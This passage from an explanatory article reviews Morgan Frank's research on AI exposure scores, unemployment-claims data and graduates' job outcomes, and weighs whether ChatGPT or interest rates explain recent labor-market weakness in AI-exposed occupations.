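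He also wanted better data on where skills come from. The US Department of Education published graduates' earnings two years after graduation, by university and major, but not how the skills taught in the same major differed between universities. Frank proposed extracting those skills from course descriptions and comparing them with what AI can do. He recommended that schools treat generative AI like calculators, as a tool students should learn to use. He cited early case studies in which it raised novices to roughly the level of experts but did not improve the experts' performance, and suggested that it might help struggling students if the result held more widely.

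### Fossil fuel workers and green jobs

At Pittsburgh, Frank used the same kind of occupational evidence to study the move away from fossil fuels. In *Location is a major barrier for transferring US fossil fuel employment to green jobs*, which appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2023, Frank, Junghyun Lim and Michaël Aklin found that location, more than skills, keeps fossil fuel workers from green jobs. Workers can have skills similar to those a green job requires but live hundreds of miles away from it, a problem that retraining doesn't solve. The result supports the 2019 paper's warning about studying skills without geography.

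Like the earlier maps, the study identifies moves workers could make and the obstacles they face. Frank has continued the research with Aklin and others. In July 2026, Frank listed two more papers as under review, one about upward mobility for fossil fuel workers in the green sector and one about what people in coal communities value in a job.

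## Testing AI's effect on jobs against unemployment and career records

At Pittsburgh, Frank looked for evidence his earlier projections lacked about who had lost their jobs and what those jobs were. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, he asked prominent labor economists where to find unemployment counts by previous occupation. They didn't know, and one Nobel laureate called it a "silly question," according to Pittwire. His team eventually obtained monthly counts for the whole country by calling state unemployment offices.

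### How unemployment risk works

Frank combines the counts with federal employment figures to calculate unemployment risk:

unemployment risk = claimants ÷ (claimants + employed workers)

Suppose that in one month, 200 people in a state who last worked in sales are receiving unemployment benefits, and 9,800 people there have sales jobs. The unemployment risk for sales workers that month is 200 ÷ 10,000, or 2%. The claims data sort workers into only 22 broad groups, so programmers and statisticians, who both belong to "computer and mathematical" occupations, get the same risk.

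The measure misses people who never claim benefits. It also counts everyone still receiving them, so it rises if more people lose their jobs or if the same number take longer to find new ones.

Even so, it supports Frank's point, from his brief to Canada's House of Commons, that employment figures can miss job losses. In Nebraska, the share of workers in computer and mathematical jobs rose and fell with those workers' unemployment risk (correlation 0.86). Across all states and occupations, the correlation between employment share and risk was only −0.13.

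### Exposure scores and unemployment before ChatGPT

*AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2025) tested a decade of AI exposure scores against unemployment claims from 2010 to 2020. Some researchers had produced these scores by rating how routine a job was, others by asking experts or gig workers what machines could do, and one by comparing job descriptions with the text of patents.

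The scores disagreed with one another. On average, one score explained only 11% of the variation in another, and some pairs were negatively correlated. Each also predicted unemployment risk poorly. The best, from the OECD study that Frank had used to check his small-cities projection, explained 10.7% of the variation across occupations, states and months. Frey and Osborne's probabilities, on which that projection relied, explained 0.1%.

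The team then combined twelve scores in an ensemble, using a type of regression that gives each score a weight and can drop a score by setting its weight to zero. Two results are easy to confuse:

- On its own, the ensemble explained 29.8% of the variation in unemployment risk.
- A model with education, skills, state, year and time of year, but no exposure scores, explained 57.4%. Adding the scores raised this to 75.5%, a gain of about 18 percentage points.

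The gain is probably what Pittwire meant by "close to 20%," although it concerns unemployment risk rather than changes in employment.

"Predicts" in the paper's title means that the scores are associated with unemployment risk, not that a higher score always goes with more unemployment. The score for exposure to large language models had a negative weight in the ensemble, so it improved the predictions partly by identifying occupations whose workers rarely claimed benefits. The data also end about two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they can't show how generative AI affected jobs.

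Frank and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established causation, but they interpret the 18-point gain as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment. That goes further than the result allows. There are only 22 occupation groups, and each exposure score stays the same from year to year, so a dozen scores together can come close to identifying a worker's group. Construction workers claim benefits much more often than teachers, partly because building work is seasonal, and a model that can distinguish the two groups will predict well whatever the scores were designed to measure. The controls for skills and education reduce this problem but probably don't eliminate it.

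The finding that the scores disagree is more secure. A government using them to decide which workers to help would have helped different people depending on which score it chose. The most useful score also varied by place, and the patent-based scores worked best in California.

### Exposure to large language models

Frank returned to the subject with four new co-authors after ChatGPT's release, in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026), a preprint revised on October 19. They asked whether the timing of recent job-market trouble fits the theory that AI caused it. If LLMs were the main cause, the worst deterioration should have come after November 2022, when ChatGPT made them widely available.

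The preprint's main exposure score comes from Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues, whose study Frank had cited in the same brief. They went through the tasks that O\*NET lists for each occupation. A task scores 1 if an LLM could cut the time it takes by at least half, 0.5 if that would require extra software built on an LLM, and 0 if neither would help enough. The occupation's score is the average:

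LLM exposure = sum of the task scores ÷ number of tasks

If four of an occupation's ten tasks score 1, four score 0.5 and two score 0, its exposure is 0.6. Dishwashers score 0, accountants 0.55, software developers 0.87 and mathematicians 1.

These numbers describe what an early-2023 model could speed up. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, point out that later researchers often treat them as current. In a test they cite, three newer AI models applied the same scoring rules and produced average exposures that differed by a factor of 3.6. Splitting a job into tasks also leaves out the judgment and relationships that connect the tasks. Frank and colleagues repeated their claims analysis with other scores, including one based on how people use Anthropic's Claude, and found the same timing.

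### Unemployment claims since 2015

The preprint's first dataset is unemployment claims from January 2015 to October 2025. The claims come from one week each month, so the team now multiplies them by four to approximate the whole month. This probably overstates the risks, because many people claim for several weeks in a row and get counted more than once. The overcounting matters less for changes over time, since it inflates every month similarly.

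| Occupation group | LLM exposure | Risk, 2015–19 | Risk, 2022 | Risk, 2023–25 | Change from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 0.74 | 3.8% | 2.4% | 4.6% | +87% |
| Office and administrative support | 0.60 | 3.3% | 2.6% | 3.2% | +22% |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.49 | 3.4% | 2.0% | 2.9% | +47% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 0.34 | 1.3% | 1.0% | 1.1% | +8% |
| Construction | 0.07 | 11.8% | 8.4% | 8.8% | +5% |

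On these averages, risk rose most in the most exposed group, which could suggest an effect of AI, but the quarterly figures show that the rise began months before ChatGPT's launch. Risk in exposed occupations reached a low point in early 2022, rose, and then leveled off, and most exposed groups ended up near their pre-pandemic levels. Computer and mathematical occupations are an exception, with a risk about a fifth higher than in 2015–19. In a few states, including California and Washington, their risk rose after the launch, and Frank and colleagues accept that timing can't rule out a contribution from AI there.

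The team also ran an algorithm that detects sudden shifts in the data without using ChatGPT's release date. It found one in April 2022 for every level of exposure, and another in spring 2023 for the more exposed occupations, after which their risk flattened or fell. The exact dates may be imprecise because the algorithm had to leave at least 12 months between shifts, and for the most exposed occupations it placed them exactly 12 months apart, every April from 2020 to 2023. The April 2022 shift also appears in the least exposed occupations, so it doesn't show a change specific to exposed workers.

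An earlier AI product, GitHub Copilot, might have caused the rise. It suggests computer code and became publicly available in June 2022. But risk also rose early for office staff, engineers and legal workers, who had little use for a coding tool.

Interest rates fit the timing better. The US Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, and the gap between exposed and unexposed occupations narrowed as they rose. According to the team's model, when the interest rate is zero, an occupation with an exposure of 1 has 66% lower unemployment risk than one with an exposure of 0. When the rate is 5%, its risk is 19% lower.

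Frank and colleagues then showed how a researcher could wrongly blame ChatGPT. A model that ignored the link between interest rates and exposed occupations showed a large increase in those occupations' risk after the launch. The increase disappeared when the team added the link to the model.

This doesn't prove that interest rates were responsible. The rate was above 3% in only two months before ChatGPT's launch, so high rates and widely available chatbots arrived almost together, and the model has little data to separate their effects. Frank and colleagues point this out. The overlap weakens any study that simply compares the periods before and after the launch, but it also limits their own case for interest rates.

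### Graduates' first jobs

New graduates often can't claim unemployment benefits, so the claims data miss many of the people who may be most vulnerable to AI. For them, the team used 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles from the data company Revelio Labs. They measured whether each graduating class was getting its usual share of exposed jobs:

job gap = (class's share of new exposed jobs − class's share of all new jobs) ÷ class's share of all new jobs

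If the class of 2022 filled 10% of all new jobs in a month but 9% of those most exposed to AI, its job gap would be −10%. The classes of 2013 to 2020 followed nearly identical paths. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did worse in the most exposed jobs, starting before ChatGPT's launch.

After the launch, the class of 2022 was also underrepresented in all but the lowest-paid 30% of jobs, and the pattern was clearer by salary than by AI exposure. That suggests a broad decline in opportunities for graduates, although it doesn't rule out AI as one of several causes.

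The team's later analysis did not support an earlier result, reported by Pittwire in April 2026, that recent graduates in AI-exposed fields spent almost a month longer looking for work than their peers. The job records end in December 2024, so the team could follow the class of 2023 for about 19 months and the class of 2024 for only seven, compared with three years for older classes. A short follow-up misses the slowest searches, and it can miss more of them for one type of job than another. When the team counted only jobs that started within 12 months of graduation, members of the class of 2023 with exposed jobs had found them slightly faster than their classmates. With a six-month limit, there was no significant difference for the class of 2024.

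Another result supports the worry about AI. Before the launch, a first job with one standard deviation more LLM exposure (a typical step up from the average) paid 4.4% more. Afterward it paid only 1.3% more, so the premium fell by about 70%. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that one would expect this drop if LLMs were to blame. However, the salaries are Revelio's estimates rather than payroll records, and the comparison doesn't identify the cause.

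### Coursework that overlaps with AI

For the third dataset, the team compared the learning objectives in about three million college syllabi with the tasks listed in O\*NET. A program scores high if its courses resemble tasks that an LLM could speed up. The score is weak evidence of whether students learn to use AI. The latest syllabi date from 2017, and computer science scores only about average, while business and public administration are near the top. Community colleges tend to score higher than research universities because their course descriptions read more like job descriptions.

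Graduates of high-scoring programs did modestly better after the launch, when they should have struggled if AI had made these skills worthless. One standard deviation more of this coursework was associated with a job search about a day longer before the launch and about three and a half days shorter afterward.

The evidence on pay is weaker than the preprint's abstract suggests. The abstract links this coursework to higher pay for graduates who enter highly exposed occupations. In the detailed results, however, graduates with more of this coursework earned slightly less in jobs one standard deviation above average exposure, by about 1% before the launch and 0.2% after it. Students also choose their own colleges and majors, so the courses may not be the reason for either pattern. The results give students little reason to abandon writing or coding, but the differences are too small to guide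 anyone's choice of degree.

### The dispute over ChatGPT's launch

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from a member of Frank's doctoral committee. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the US. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations had fallen 16% relative to other workers, while experienced workers' employment held steady. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI does the work rather than helping someone do it.

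The gap reached about 19% in their August 2026 revision, according to Frank's preprint. It came from reduced hiring rather than dismissals, and it remained when the team excluded technology firms and controlled for how sensitive jobs were to interest rates. The interest-rate control matters most here because it directly tests Frank's preferred explanation.

Frank and colleagues reply that the payroll gap widened gradually instead of opening in November 2022, which they consider consistent with a cause that predates ChatGPT. They add that the gap shrinks when researchers control for education, as it would if the market had weakened for graduates in general. The first point is not decisive, since a technology that employers adopt gradually would also produce a widening gap. The second is stronger, but part of the gap remains after controlling for education. The payroll data also run until mid-2026,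 well past the end of the LinkedIn job records.

The two teams' findings are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. Unemployment claims can stay flat while firms stop hiring beginners, because people file claims after losing a job, and these beginners never had one.

Economists at the regional Federal Reserve banks have also found signs of an AI effect. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a Cleveland Fed study from November, Kaymak (2026) found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young people. Workers were taking longer to find new jobs, but they weren't leaving or losing jobs at a higher rate. In *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, a Dallas Fed article from September, Smith (2026) concluded that generative AI had probably reduced demand for workers whose tasks it can do more efficiently.

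Other recent studies suggest a smaller role for AI. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, a Richmond Fed paper, found that the chance of finding a job had fallen most for workers in highly exposed occupations who had strong ties to the labor market. But less exposed workers accounted for about half of the total decline since mid-2023. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. Frank's preprint also cites New York Fed researchers who found that job postings in exposed occupations began their relative decline before ChatGPT.

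Together, these studies make it unlikely that ChatGPT's launch set off the downturn in exposed occupations. They leave open whether AI has since made the downturn worse, particularly for people looking for their first job. Frank and colleagues say that settling the question will require records that link which firms actually use AI to what happened to their workers.

### How Frank's two papers fit together

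The 2025 paper associates technology with unemployment, while the 2026 preprint casts doubt on whether AI caused a recent rise in it. These findings don't contradict each other because the papers address different questions. The first mostly compares occupations across a ten-year period before ChatGPT, using scores for many technologies, including robots and ordinary software. The second examines when exposed occupations began to deteriorate and whether LLMs could be the reason.

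The 2025 paper warned that relying on a single exposure score would misrepresent AI's effects, yet the preprint's main analysis relies on one. The team tried other scores one at a time but didn't report an ensemble. Another result in the preprint is a reason to be careful with the earlier 18-point gain. In one of its models, allowing for fixed differences among the 22 occupation groups raised the variance explained from 39.9% to 56.0%, without any new information about AI. The models use different years and controls, so the gains aren't directly comparable, but much of the variation in unemployment risk comes from lasting differences between types of work.

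### What Frank says about AI and jobs

In the April 2026 interview with Pittwire, Frank's best guess was that higher interest rates caused the 2022 shift. He argued that they made technology startups less attractive to investors, so the startups had to cut staff to survive. The October preprint includes three other possible causes, which are the end of a pandemic hiring boom, changes in remote work, and a tax rule that made software developers more expensive to employ. It doesn't establish which of the four was responsible.

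Frank uses AI for writing and coding, and he expects its effects on the economy to become impossible to ignore. He told Pittwire that we are "still in this transition period," and that broader changes will come when companies build AI into the software people already use.

A Sloan Foundation grant and a gift from Microsoft's AI Economy Institute funded Frank's work on the preprint. The authors declare no competing interests, although Microsoft has a commercial interest in AI and one co-author works for Revelio Labs, which supplied the LinkedIn data. Anyone can download the unemployment claims data and check the results based on it, but researchers have to request or buy the LinkedIn profiles from Revelio.

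Frank and his co-authors call their main finding "a descriptive statement about the past, not a forecast." AI models have continued to improve since the period their data cover, and Frank and his co-authors cite a study by Jacob Dominski and Yong Suk Lee that compared successive periods and found associations that had not been detectable earlier. According to Lund and colleagues, the study found that employment fell and unemployment rose in occupations highly exposed to AI between the winters of 2022–23 and 2024–25.
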